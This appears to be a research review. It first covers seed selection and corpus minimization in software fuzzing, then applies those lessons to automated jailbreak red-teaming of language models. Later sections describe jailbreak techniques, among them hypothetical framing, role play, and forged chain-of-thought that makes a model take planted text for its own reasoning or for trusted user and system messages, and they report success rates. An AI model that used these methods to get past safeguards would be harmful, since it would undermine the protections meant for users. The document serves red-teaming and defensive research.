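Fuzzing researchers were slow to take the choice of seeds seriously. Klees and colleagues reviewed 32 fuzzing papers published between 2012 and 2018 and found that most treated seeds as if any would work equally well. Nine said only that their seeds were valid files, and ten didn't say whether their seeds were valid.

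Klees and colleagues then showed how misleading this could be. The original tests of AFLFast, the modified version of AFL, had started from an empty file. On the tool nm, AFLFast found a median of 1,239 crashing inputs in 24 hours from an empty file, while AFL found 448. When both started from a small valid program, the medians were 24 and 23, so AFLFast's advantage had disappeared. The ranking of two fuzzers can therefore depend on the seed. These counts don't show that an empty file finds more bugs, because many crashing inputs can come from a single bug.

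The best seed also depended on how much feedback the fuzzer had. On FFmpeg, a video-processing program, AFL with its coverage feedback switched off found no crashing inputs from an empty file and about 5,000 from a small valid video. With feedback on, the empty file was the better seed, leading to about 380 crashing inputs compared with about 100 from the video.

### The readelf test

*Seed Selection for Successful Fuzzing* (Herrera, Gunadi and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments that used more than 33 years of processor time. One experiment repeated an earlier comparison of fuzzers on readelf, a tool that displays the contents of compiled Linux programs. These programs use a format called ELF, but in the earlier comparison every fuzzer had started from a generic string of text characters.

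Herrera and colleagues tried three starting points: the same text, one valid ELF file, and 366 ELF files that a program had selected from a collection of 104,737. They ran each of three fuzzers five times from each starting point, for ten hours per run.

AFLFast covered less than 1% of readelf's code when it started from the text and about 38% when it started from the single ELF file. As with the PNG marker, it needed a valid file to get past the first checks. The 366 files hardly improved coverage further for AFLFast or for another fuzzer, honggfuzz, but they raised AFL++'s coverage to about 60%. AFL++ used a feature that tracks the values a program compares its input with, which helps a fuzzer pass such checks.

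A more advanced fuzzer may therefore be able to use variety that a simpler one can't. But Herrera and colleagues did not see this extra benefit for AFL++ on any of five other programs they tested, so it may be specific to readelf. The gain from having one valid file is much easier to explain.

### How to shrink a corpus

Cutting 104,737 files to 366 is an example of corpus minimization, which tries to remove seeds that add nothing new. Large collections often contain many such seeds. The largest corpus that Herrera and colleagues found in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, had 62,726 seeds and belonged to Suricata, a network security program. Removing exact copies left 31,234. AFL's minimizer, afl-cmin, then reduced these to 145, less than 0.3% of the original number.

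A minimizer runs the target program on each seed and records which behaviors it triggers. In practice, a behavior is usually a jump from one block of code to another. Suppose a corpus has five seeds that trigger six behaviors between them:

| Seed | Behaviors it triggers |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| D | 1, 2 |
| E | 6 |

If *U* is the set of all behaviors the corpus triggers and *Sᵢ* is the set seed *i* triggers, the task is to find the fewest seeds whose sets together make up *U*. This is called the minimum set cover problem. Here the answer is A and B. Seed D is redundant because A triggers everything D does, and E is redundant because of B.

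Finding the smallest set of seeds can take very long for a large corpus, so most minimizers use a greedy method, which repeatedly picks the seed that adds the most new behaviors. In this example, it would start with C, which triggers four. It would then need one more seed for behavior 1 and another for behavior 6, ending with three seeds instead of two.

Herrera and colleagues built OptiMin, a minimizer that finds the smallest possible corpus. It took less than two and a half minutes on average once the behaviors had been recorded. The corpora from afl-cmin were on average nine times larger, largely because afl-cmin also distinguishes seeds by how often they trigger each jump. Removing most of the redundancy mattered, but the choice of minimizer made no statistically significant difference to the bugs found or the code covered.

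### Too many seeds and too few

For their main experiment, Herrera and colleagues collected about a million usable files in 14 formats. They compared the full collections with smaller sets that three minimizers selected from them, the seeds supplied with two fuzzing benchmarks, and a single "empty" seed. This seed was an empty file for some formats and a tiny file with just enough content to pass the first checks for others. They ran each combination 30 times, for 18 hours each time.

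Their results for AFL on poppler, a library that reads PDF files, show what can go wrong with both extremes. Seven known bugs turned up from at least one set of seeds:

| Starting seeds | Number of files | Code covered | Bugs found, of 7 | Average time to the easiest bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full collection | 99,986 | 36% | 0 | Never found |
| "Empty" seed | 1 | 1.5% | 1 | 15 seconds |
| Supplied with the benchmark | 392 | 41% | 4 | 5 minutes |
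| Minset | 237 | 41% | 6 | 8 minutes |
| afl-cmin | 2,273 | 41% | 4 | 67 minutes |
| OptiMin, favoring small files | 222 | 41% | 4 | 8 minutes |

The differences among the three minimizers are not very meaningful, because some of these bugs appeared in only a few of the 30 runs.

The full collection failed because it was too large for AFL to try every PDF even once in 18 hours, which left no time to mutate them. The same thing happened with guetzli, an image compressor. AFL tested 0.84 files a second and would have needed about 40 hours to get through 120,000 images. With the minimized corpora, it tested between two and five files a second and found guetzli's known bug. With the "empty" seed, it ran 229 tests a second but never found that bug.

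Across all the programs, AFL and AFL++ found 41 bugs from the "empty" seed, and for 21 of them no other starting point was faster. But this seed was also the most likely to miss a bug. Herrera and colleagues suggest that it exposes shallow bugs quickly because a tiny file has fewer places to change, so the fuzzer finds the right change sooner. In three cases where the "empty" seed clearly did best, the fuzzer needed about half as many mutations as it did from other seeds. It didn't run noticeably faster in those cases, so speed doesn't explain the result.

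Starting from valid files can also make some bugs harder to find. One bug in libtiff, a library for TIFF images, occurs when the file's list of images loops back on itself. AFL found this bug in 11 of 30 runs from an empty file, and in at most one run from any other corpus. The researchers suspect that mutating a valid TIFF file usually breaks its list, so the program rejects the file. From an empty file, AFL could build a malformed list that the program still accepted. They recommend a separate run from an empty seed to find shallow bugs quickly, but advise against using an empty seed in industrial-scale fuzzing.

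The seeds supplied with the Magma benchmark did best on it, leading to 21 of the 25 Magma bugs that the fuzzers found in these experiments. But the seeds triggered three of those bugs, all in PHP, without any mutation. They included test images that PHP's developers had kept after fixing the bugs, so bugs that people had already found were counted as the fuzzer's.

Two of the poppler bugs in the table are better evidence for good seeds. AFL found them only when it started from minimized corpora. Seven fuzzers had missed both in earlier Magma tests that used more than 200,000 hours of processor time in total. Each new bug tends to take exponentially more computing power to find, so using a better corpus can take much less computing power than searching longer.

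### Useful seeds that coverage overlooks

Minimization can also discard useful seeds. In Herrera and colleagues' results for libxml2, both the full collection and the benchmark's own seeds led to a bug that none of the minimized corpora exposed. The researchers compare minimization to lossy compression because it discards any seed that reaches no new code, even if that seed puts the program in an unusual state. An earlier study, *Corpus Distillation for Effective Fuzzing* (Herrera, Friedlander and colleagues, 2019), reports 33 bugs in real-world programs, and no single minimizer led to all of them.

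*Peeling Off the Cocoon* (Qian, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how this happens. A program checks the letters of its input in order and crashes if the input begins with "hello". The corpus contains "abcde", "jello" and an empty string. All three fail on the first letter, so they run the same code, and afl-cmin keeps only the empty string because it is the shortest.

But "jello" is one letter away from the crash. In 30 runs of up to 24 hours, AFL++ found the crash every time when it started from "jello", in just over two minutes on average. When it started from the empty string, it found the crash in only nine runs, which took about 11 hours on average.

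Qian and colleagues built PoCo to recover such seeds. It disables a check that blocks the seeds, reruns the minimizer and keeps any seed that now reaches new code. With the first check disabled, "jello" gets further than the other two. On eight real test programs, PoCo added between 2 and 40 seeds to afl-cmin's selection within two hours.

The benefit was small. AFL++ found 39 bugs with PoCo's seeds and 37 with afl-cmin's, but adding the same number of seeds at random led to 38. Running PoCo for 120 hours did not increase the total. OptiMin's very small corpora did worst, with 35 bugs, and keeping every seed did best, with 40. This is compatible with the poppler result because a full corpus is mainly a problem when it uses up the budget, and these collections had only 1,000 to 1,300 files, few enough for AFL++ to get through.

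Seeds can also be chosen by criteria other than coverage. *Selecting Initial Seeds for Better JVM Fuzzing* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested ten selection methods on Java virtual machines, the software that runs Java programs. Each seed is a program, and a failure shows up as an inconsistency, where different virtual machines handle the same program differently.

Some of their methods chose seeds for variety without running them. These methods turned each program into a list of features, then repeatedly picked the program farthest from its nearest neighbor among those already chosen. The features could be the words in the program or its control flow, the order in which its instructions can run. The table shows the average number of distinct inconsistencies two fuzzers found in 24 hours when starting from one collection of 469 programs.

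| Seeds | JavaTailor | VECT |
|---|---|---|
| All 469 | 5.4 | 9.0 |
| Half, chosen at random | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| Half, chosen by code coverage | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| Half, chosen for varied words | 9.6 | 7.6 |
| Half, chosen for varied control flow | 12.0 | 16.2 |

Choosing seeds with varied control flow was clearly the best method. It took 30 seconds, while measuring and processing coverage took more than 60 hours. But choosing for variety helped reliably only when the researchers measured the right kind of variety. Choosing seeds with varied words worked well with JavaTailor, but with VECT it did worse than using every seed.

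Gao and colleagues also collected 942 ordinary programs from GitHub. Their two older collections, made up of programs that had revealed bugs in the past, exposed 28 and 24 distinct inconsistencies. The GitHub programs exposed only 17, but eight of those were new. When the researchers tested the latest virtual machines, they reported 25 bugs to developers, seven of which they had found only with GitHub seeds.

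### Whether language models can supply the seeds

*SeedAIchemy* (Wen, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct comparison of human and model-made corpora. The researchers ran AFL++ for 24 hours on nine software libraries from Magma, ten times for each of four corpora.

Experts curated one corpus by hand. A second came from G²FUZZ, which has a language model write scripts that generate files. SeedAIchemy instead uses language models to write search terms for finding existing files on the web, on GitHub and in bug reports. The last corpus was a single file picked at random from the experts' collection.

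| Corpus | Average bugs triggered | Code covered, relative to experts' corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Single file | 19.9 | 68% |
| Generated by a model's scripts | 25.1 | 76% |
| Found through a model's searches | 33.9 | 91% |
| Curated by experts | 35.3 | 100% |

The experts' corpus triggered 15.4 more bugs than the single file. The searches achieved about 90% of that gain, at a model cost of about six cents per corpus, while the generated files achieved about a third. Language models could therefore replace most of the work of finding good files, but they were much less successful at generating them.

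The experts' small lead may overstate their advantage, because Herrera and colleagues found PHP test files among Magma's seeds. However, SeedAIchemy could have collected similar files, since it searches bug reports for attachments that once caused failures. Newer models may also write better files than those in this test.

*FuzzWise* (Dhulipala, Rong and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for model-written seeds, but on an easier test. GPT‑4 writes one input at a time, and a second model-based component predicts whether it will reach new code. If the prediction is no, GPT‑4 tries again. The method works without running the program, which is useful when running it is slow or impossible.

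The researchers gave FuzzWise five minutes on each of 100 short programs submitted to coding contests. On the Java programs, its seeds triggered about two errors on average, compared with one for the best of three methods based on random seeds. The study did not include human-written seeds, and a contest entry is far simpler than a PDF library, so the results can't show that models have replaced people at writing seeds.

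Teams with a strong incentive to win used both kinds of seed. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defense research agency DARPA in August 2025, seven automated systems spent about 143 hours finding and fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined the code of all seven. Six had language models write seeds, and five of those also used corpora that their teams had collected before the competition.

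The models wrote seeds for two purposes. Some worked out the expected input format from the code and produced files to start the search. Others wrote an input to get the fuzzer past a check where it was stuck, as the human seed does in the "bad!" example. All six teams had the models write Python scripts that produce the inputs instead of writing the inputs directly.

The Trail of Bits system came second with model-written seeds and no collected corpus. This shows that a team can do well without a collected corpus, though one might still have helped. The final ranking is weak evidence about seeds, because the scoring also rewarded fixes and most of the systems had language models write crashing inputs directly as well as seeds.

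### Which lessons apply to jailbreaks

The comparison with jailbreaks is limited because most human-made seeds in software fuzzing are ordinary photos and documents that nobody designed to break anything. A jailbreak is more like a file attached to a bug report, since it already contains someone's idea for causing a failure. A good jailbreak may therefore be harder to replace than a good seed PDF.

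The advice to remove duplicates applies equally to attacks on language models, because it depends on having a limited budget rather than on code coverage. In the PAPILLON experiments, GPTFuzzer was allowed 100 queries for its 77 seeds, which put it in much the same position as AFL with 120,000 images. Exact copies are easy to remove, but a public collection will also contain many near-copies, which are harder to recognize, because people constantly borrow and alter one another's jailbreaks.

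Variety should matter more than number for jailbreak seeds too, but there is little direct evidence. GPTFuzzer solved more hard questions from its five best seeds than from all 77, but Yu and colleagues chose those five for their success, not their variety. The Java results are also a reason not to measure variety by wording alone. Two role-play prompts can share almost no words and still exploit the same weakness, just as two programs can use different words and have the same control flow.

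The lesson that applies most directly to jailbreak research is to report the seeds. A change of seed can erase AFLFast's lead over AFL, and it could do the same to one jailbreak program's lead over another. Researchers should publish their seeds, test more than one set and say how many already work on the target. Otherwise a program may get credit for attacks that people wrote, as happened with the PHP bugs. Yu and colleagues avoided this in one of their tests by using only the 46 questions that none of their human-written templates had solved.

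Minimization by set cover is harder to transfer, because there is no accepted list of behaviors for a set of prompts to cover. A team could instead record which harmful questions each prompt gets a model to answer and keep the smallest set of prompts that covers all those questions. But this would discard every prompt that fails on the target, including the 47 GPTFuzzer templates that had never worked on Llama 2. Like "jello", those templates were more useful than their initial results suggested, because GPTFuzzer could develop them into attacks that worked.

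PoCo's remedy of switching off a check has a possible equivalent for prompts. A team could try the failed prompts on a less robust model and keep those that work there. This test would have kept most of the 47 templates, because they had worked on ChatGPT. It would still miss a prompt that works only on the robust model after some change, and the method would need testing on current models.

The results for empty seeds are the least certain to apply to jailbreak searches. AFL could build on an empty file because it used coverage to detect progress, and without that feedback it found nothing in FFmpeg. Jailbreak searches lack coverage, which suggests that they need good seeds more. But a language model that writes attacks can already produce a well-formed prompt, while a fuzzer that flips bits has to discover the file format.

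Running a search without human seeds is still a useful check, because familiar seeds can limit a jailbreak search, just as valid TIFF files limited AFL. For example, a search restricted to small changes to the three famous jailbreaks that failed on Llama 3.1 might have missed harmful questions that the model answered when asked plainly.

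## Whether automated attackers keep producing different attacks

An automated attacker with a high success rate may be using one idea repeatedly. If a developer trains a model on those attacks, the model may still be vulnerable to different ones. The variety of the attacks also affects how much people can add, because an automated attacker that keeps finding new ideas leaves fewer for them to find.

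### Why rewarding success narrows an attacker

If reinforcement learning rewards an attacker for success but not for variety, a small advantage for one idea compounds. Suppose an attacker has ten ideas and uses each a tenth of the time. One works 60% of the time and the other nine work 50% of the time. In a simple model, each round of training multiplies an idea's share of the attacks by its success rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The best idea makes up 41% of the attacks after ten rounds, 81% after 20 and 96% after 30. By then the attacker has almost stopped using the other nine, even though each still works half the time.

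Luck can have the same effect when all the ideas are equally good. An idea that happens to succeed more often in an early batch becomes more common, so later batches contain more of its successes to reinforce.

### How to measure variety

Researchers often measure the variety of a set of attacks with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two attacks is usually 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, so it is 0 when the lists point in the same direction. The variety of the set is the average distance over all pairs.

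This average can hide repetition. Suppose 100 attacks consist of two prompts copied 50 times each, and the two prompts are 0.6 apart. About half of all pairs contain one copy of each prompt, so the average distance is about 0.3. A set of 100 different attacks, each 0.3 from every other, would score about the same.

Embeddings also reflect the subject of a text, which may have nothing to do with how the attack works. The *AutoRed* system has a language model write each attack from the viewpoint of a different persona, such as an engineer or a pharmacist. The average distance between its hardest attacks was 0.83, compared with 0.65 for GPTFuzzer and 0.47 for GCG. But all of AutoRed's attacks follow one pattern, in which someone with a plausible background asks a professional-sounding question. The personas work in healthcare, construction, manufacturing and other fields, so much of the distance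 may come from the range of subjects, and nearly all the attacks could still belong to one class.

The AutoRed paper also measured how far attacks had moved from their seeds. GPTFuzzer, which mutates human-written templates, scored 0.91, and AutoRed's two sets of attacks scored 0.89 and 0.93. The seed in this test was probably the plain harmful question. Putting a question inside a long template changes its embedding a great deal, even if the template is old, so a large distance from the seed is poor evidence of a new idea. It is also unclear what AutoRed's attacks were compared with, since the system is meant to work without seed instructions.

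Another measure is the number of clusters, or groups of attacks whose embeddings are close together. The count depends on how close the embeddings have to be. A strict threshold splits rewordings of one template into separate clusters, and a loose one merges different ideas. The count also tends to rise with sample size, so a program that produced 10,000 attacks will usually look more varied than a person who wrote 50.

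The number of attack classes is closest to what a testing team wants to know. But somebody has to define the classes and assign each attack to one, and people may disagree about both. If a program assigns the attacks, it may put a new kind of attack into the nearest existing class, where nobody will notice it.

### An attacker that narrowed as it improved

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tracked how varied an attacker model's attacks were during training. The attacker was Qwen2.5‑14B, and the defender was a smaller model, Phi‑4‑mini. For each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful goals, and a classifier judged which ones succeeded. The attacker earned reward only for success. After every two attacker updates, Tava trained the defender to refuse attacks that had just worked. Tava did three separate runs of 24 attacker updates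 each.

After each update, the attacker also wrote eight attacks on each of 26 other goals. Tava compared only attacks on the same goal, which stops differences of subject from inflating the score. If *d_b*(*u*) is the average embedding distance between attacks on goal *b* after update *u*, the share of the original variety that remains is

Σ *d_b*(*u*) / Σ *d_b*(0),

where both sums run over the goals. The table shows the results after the last update, with success measured against the original defender.

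| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety remaining | 64% | 60% | 62% |
| Variety remaining, attacks of similar length | 72% | 67% | 71% |
| Goals reached by the first attack, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Goals reached by the first attack, after training | 73% | 58% | 81% |
| Near-duplicates, before training | 4.5% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Near-duplicates, after training | 21.2% | 19.2% | 13.0% |
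| Most common family's share of successes | 79% | 63% | 32% |

The attacker became far more successful, but its attacks lost over a third of their variety. Part of the loss is due to length, because the attacks grew longer in every run and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss was closer to 30%.

In two of the runs, variety rose to 141% and 166% of its original level before it fell. A team that checked its attacker early in training could have concluded that there was no problem.

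The last row of the table comes from sorting the successful training attacks into seven families. Runs 1 and 3 lost almost the same amount of variety by the embedding measure, but their mixes of attacks were very different. In Run 1, 79% of successes belonged to one family, hypothetical framing, which presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment. In Run 3, four families each made up 17% to 32% of successes.

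Training also led the attacker to succeed with hypothetical framing. None of the untrained attacker's 20 successes used it, but 63% of the successes in the last three updates did. A trained attacker can therefore adopt a more effective kind of attack and then overuse it.

The family labels are rough, because a program assigned each attack to the family whose description had the most similar embedding. The program was supposed to label an attack "Other" if no description was similar enough, but it gave that label to none of the roughly 6,200 successful attacks from the untrained attacker and the first and last three updates. Either none of these attacks fell outside the seven families, or the program failed to detect the ones that did.

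Tava ended training after seeing variety fall below a preset threshold in all three runs, so the final figures may slightly exaggerate the loss. Tava also did no comparison run with a different reward, so the experiment can't establish that rewarding only success caused the loss. But Tava was trying to reproduce a loss of variety that Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported earlier in 2026, and succeeded with different models.

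### Training against many defenders

OpenAI had the same problem when developing GPT‑Red. Its attackers often used a narrower range of attacks over time when they faced a single defender. Those trained against a fixed defender were especially prone to this, and did worse against defenders they had not trained against. Letting the defender learn should help, because an overused attack eventually stops working, but Tava's attacker still narrowed its range against a learning defender.

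OpenAI reduced the problem by training the attacker against many defenders that were robust to different kinds of attack. Suppose one idea beats defender A but never defender B, and another beats B but never A. An attacker that faces only A can forget the second idea, but one that faces both has to keep both ideas and work out which to use.

To test whether GPT‑Red varies its attacks, OpenAI trained an early version against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. The attacks didn't always work on the others, which suggests that GPT‑Red had adapted to each defender. But two wordings of the same idea can work on different models, so the result doesn't show how many kinds of attack it found.

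OpenAI's researchers also looked through GPT‑Red's attacks and found them very diverse, even within a single training scenario. They did not report a variety score, so we can't tell whether GPT‑Red kept more of its original variety than Tava's attacker did.

### Rewarding variety directly

A developer can also change the attacker's reward, for example by adding a bonus for attacks that differ from earlier ones. The bonus has the same weaknesses as the measure of difference it uses. If difference is measured with embeddings, an attacker can earn the bonus by changing only the subject.

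Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) train a model to produce each output in proportion to its reward instead of concentrating on the best one. In the example with ten ideas, the idea that works 60% of the time would make up about 12% of the attacks, and each of the others about 10%.

*Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train a small attacker against Gemma 3 4B. When the attacker had only learned to imitate example attacks, 8% of its attacks succeeded and their average similarity was 0.62. After training with this method, 79% succeeded and the average similarity fell to 0.54, so success and variety can improve together. However, the sample attacks are mostly plain harmful requests on different subjects, so the attacker may have learned to ask for more kinds of thing without learning more ways around a refusal. The paper also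 doesn't include an attacker trained on success alone, which would have shown how much variety the method preserved.

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) instead specifies which kinds of variety to look for. Its method, QDRT, uses a grid of 14 categories of harm and 11 styles of attack, such as role play, slang and misspelling. The aim is to fill each of the 154 cells with an effective attack.

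1. The system picks a cell and asks an attacker for a prompt in that category and style.
2. The target model replies, and judge models estimate the probability that the reply is unsafe, that it falls in the requested category and that the prompt has the requested style.
3. The attacker's reward is the product of the three probabilities, so a successful attack in the wrong style earns little.
4. The system stores the attack under the category and style it actually has, and each cell keeps its most harmful examples for further training.

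Each of four attackers is responsible for a few styles. The system periodically reassigns the styles based on which ones each attacker produces most.

The table compares QDRT, a GFlowNet and REINFORCE on Llama 3.1 8B. REINFORCE is a standard reinforcement learning method, and here it was rewarded only for harmful replies. The best attack in each filled cell has a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, and the total score is the sum of these.

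| Method | Cells filled | Total score, out of 154 |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 58% | 64.2 |
| GFlowNet | 74% | 80.2 |
| QDRT | 96% | 102.2 |

Dividing the total score by the number of filled cells gives about 0.7 for all three methods. QDRT's best attacks were therefore about as harmful as the others', but they covered more of the grid. This is good evidence that an attacker will produce variety if its developers specify the variety they want and reward it.

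The comparison favors QDRT, since it was the only one of the three methods that trained on the grid used to score them. The model that labeled attack styles could also have been unreliable, but QDRT still came first when Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel them. The attackers were all based on GPT‑2, a very small and old model, so a current one might do better with any of these methods.

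The grid also limits what QDRT can find. An attack in a twelfth style has no cell of its own, so the judge assigns it to one of the existing 11 styles. Filling 96% of the grid means QDRT found nearly every combination of style and harm its designers had listed. If a person discovers a new style, the developers can add it to the grid, and QDRT can try it on all 14 categories of harm.

### Variety and novelty

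A varied set of attacks may contain nothing new. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues ran an evolutionary search that tried several encodings, languages and file formats, and disguised its instructions as system logs or finished tasks. They noticed no completely new strategy, but they looked only "at a glance", so they could have missed one. The search stored its attacks in something like QDRT's grid, but sorted them by length and diversity, neither of which requires a new idea.

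GPT‑Red's fake chain of thought is better evidence of novelty. OpenAI reports that the attacker began training with crude demands to ignore earlier instructions and only later imitated the target's own reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) calls the same kind of attack CoT Forgery and tests it on six OpenAI models. On 313 harmful requests, ordinary attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time, while forged reasoning succeeded 17% to 52% of the time against the GPT‑5 models and over 80% of the time against the other three.

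Ye had already entered the attack in a public contest to break OpenAI's open model gpt‑oss, according to another participant, ndurner, in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. A notice about one of the leading teams from the research center MCML, *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), is dated August 27, 2025, so people had found the attack almost a year before OpenAI announced GPT‑Red. The gap between the two discoveries may have been shorter, because an early version of GPT‑Red found the attack.

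OpenAI's claim that the attacker discovered the idea independently is plausible, but it's hard to rule out that the attacker learned it from descriptions of forged reasoning or similar older attacks in its training data.

Even if a program discovered forged reasoning independently, that wouldn't show that programs find classes of attack that people miss, because people found this one too, without training a model on the scale of GPT‑Red. Forged reasoning may have been relatively easy to find once models had a separate place for private reasoning. Stronger evidence would be a class of attack that people found and programs looked for but missed, or the reverse.

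The human researchers also worked out why the attack succeeds. Tags in the chat template mark whether each piece of text comes from the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues trained a classifier to identify, from a model's internal activity, which of these sources the model was treating the text as. When text sounded like reasoning, the classifier gave a probability of about 85% that the model was treating it as its own reasoning, even when the tags marked it as the user's.

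Other tests supported this explanation. Forged reasoning worked almost as well when its justification was absurd (60%) as when it was plausible (63%). When the researchers kept the argument but removed the model's characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The models evidently inferred the text's source from its style.

The same weakness seems to explain more familiar attacks. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the model was least likely to mistake planted text for the user's, and 70% of the time when it was most likely to. Forged reasoning, fake user commands and fake system messages might therefore count as one class of attack or three, depending on how finely they are divided. The explanation also suggests other attacks to try, since an attacker could imitate any source that a model trusts. GPT‑Red earned rewards for successful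 attacks but not for explaining why they worked.

### How varied human attacks are

People also tend to repeat similar attacks, especially when they compete for prizes. The competition held by Nasr and colleagues offered $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, and an entrant could take the prize from someone else by finding a shorter one. The organizers hoped this would encourage innovation, but it also gave entrants a reason to keep trimming a prompt that already worked. Entrants produced 265 successful attacks against the Spotlighting defense and 178 against another, Prompt Sandwiching, but these counts are weak evidence of how many different ideas they had.

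People can also arrive at the same idea, either independently or by copying. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago attacked the smaller gpt‑oss model with a template that imitated compliant reasoning, repeated up to 1,500 times. Their attack closely resembles the one Ye entered in the contest. In the late-2025 competition, a single template worked in about half of the scenarios, and Inie and colleagues found through interviews that attackers constantly borrowed from one another.

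*WildTeaming at Scale* compared human tactics with PAIR's, but the results were mixed, depending on which human collection was used, and it did not count classes of attack. A fairer comparison would give people and a program the same targets and goals, then take an equal number of successful attacks from each. The same reviewers would sort all of these into classes without knowing which were written by people.

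### Counting what each side adds

Suppose a team sorts all its successful attacks this way and finds that people produced 30 classes, the program produced 40, and 20 of these are the same. Of the 50 classes in total, 20 came only from the program and 10 came only from people, so the team would have missed those 10 without the people.

The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many classes nobody has found. Ecologists use the same reasoning, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. Here, people found 20 of the program's 40 classes, or half. If the program's classes are a fair sample of all those that exist, people have found about half of everything. Since they found 30 classes, the total is about 60. In general, if people find *h* classes, the program finds *p* and both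 find *m*, the estimate is

*N* = *h* × *p* / *m* = 30 × 40 / 20 = 60.

This would leave only 10 classes undiscovered, but the estimate is too low if some classes are easy for both people and the program to find. Suppose there are really 150 classes, 18 easy and 132 hard. People and the program both find all the easy ones. People also find 12 of the hard ones, and the program finds 22. If they find these independently, they will have about 12 × 22 / 132 = 2 hard classes in common. The team again sees 30 classes from people, 40 from the program and 20 in common, and again estimates a total of 60, but 100 classes remain undiscovered.

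The problem is worse when people copy public jailbreaks and the program learned from the same ones, because the overlap will be large even if both have missed most of the attacks that exist. A team should therefore usually treat the estimate as a minimum.

The estimate can be too high when people and the program search in different places. If only people can hide attacks in images, for example, many of their classes can't overlap with the program's. An overlap of 5 instead of 20 would raise the estimate to 240. The calculation is more reliable if the team includes only attacks that both sides could make. Attacks that only one side could make still count towards what that side adds, but the team should list them separately.

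The team should also check whether finding the 10 extra classes required people or just more searching. It can do this by spending as much on another run of the program as it spent on the human testing. If that run finds eight new classes, including most of those that only people had found, the people mainly saved time. If it finds only one, and people had not found that one, the people were finding attacks that the program was unlikely to find soon.

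## How to divide the work between people and programs

Testing a language model involves several jobs, and people are better at some of them and programs at others.

| Job | Who does it better | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what counts as a failure and what an attacker may do | People | How much of this a model could draft |
| Writing the first examples of an attack class | People, mainly where failed attempts give little feedback | How often a trained attacker will find new classes by itself |
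| Varying and adapting attacks | Programs | How well experts would do with the same access to the target |
| Judging results | Programs for most replies, people for a sample and for specialist subjects | How often judges are wrong about current attacks |
| Turning a find into a repair | Programs for producing training examples, people for choosing the repair | Whether a repair stops the whole class |

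### Deciding what counts as a failure

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe the work of Microsoft's AI red team. They recommend starting with the harm a product could cause and working backwards to the attacks that might lead to it. The same model is riskier when it summarizes patient records than when it helps with creative writing. Testers can also skip attacks that rely on abilities the model lacks, such as requests written in an encoding that a small model can't read.

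The team found some failures that a search for jailbreaks would never turn up. One video-processing product used an outdated version of FFmpeg, and an attacker could upload a specially made file to reach the company's internal systems. The team also tested how a chatbot replied to people in distress, who aren't attacking anything. It is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for telling acceptable replies from risky ones. A program can apply such guidelines once they exist.

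A model can do some of the drafting. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026), people chose the goals, and a large language model used a short description of each to write specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a rubric for judging replies. On some goals, every attacker scored zero because the model's instructions had drifted from the original goal, so the attackers were pursuing something the final test didn't measure. Someone reading a few of the instructions before training could have noticed this.

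### People who helped a fuzzer

*Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017) describes the closest precedent in software for asking people for seeds. HaCRS was built on an automated system that had competed in an earlier DARPA contest. That system combined AFL with a tool that analyzes a program's checks and calculates inputs to pass them. When it stopped making progress, HaCRS requested human help.

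Most of the helpers were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and needed no knowledge of computer science. Each worker got a short description of a program, records of earlier sessions with it and a terminal for interacting with it. The screen also listed messages that the program could print but hadn't yet. The worker had to make the program run code that no earlier input had reached. HaCRS passed successful inputs to the fuzzer for mutation and showed some of the fuzzer's own inputs to later workers.

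The researchers tested 85 programs, each with at least one known vulnerability:

| Method | Programs crashed, of 85 |
|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers alone | 0 |
| Fuzzer alone | 28 |
| Fuzzer and analysis tool | 36 |
| Fuzzer and people | 48 |
| Fuzzer, analysis tool and people | 56 |

Workers who crashed nothing by themselves helped the full system crash 20 more programs. In one case, they typed valid equations into a calculator program, and the fuzzer crashed it by altering one of the equations. The fuzzer found no crash in an hour when it started from machine-made inputs.

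The researchers spent about $2,000 on just over 300 workers across all their experiments, or roughly $100 for each additional program crashed. Five computer science students also helped. They wrote only 115 inputs and hardly changed the overall results, although they found one bug by hand.

People helped most when a program did something they could understand. In a pizza-ordering program, they reached 52% of the code, compared with 19% for the automated methods. Of six programs that required technical knowledge and whose actions had little everyday meaning, the fuzzer crashed one with human help and three with the analysis tool. The test set also excluded programs that didn't use readable text, which reduced it from 250 programs to 85.

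A language model can now work out how to order a pizza, so Mechanical Turk workers would probably add less today. But the way HaCRS used them is still a good example for testing teams to follow. It brought people in when the search was stuck, gave them a narrow task and rewarded them only for reaching something new.

### People who told a fuzzer what progress means

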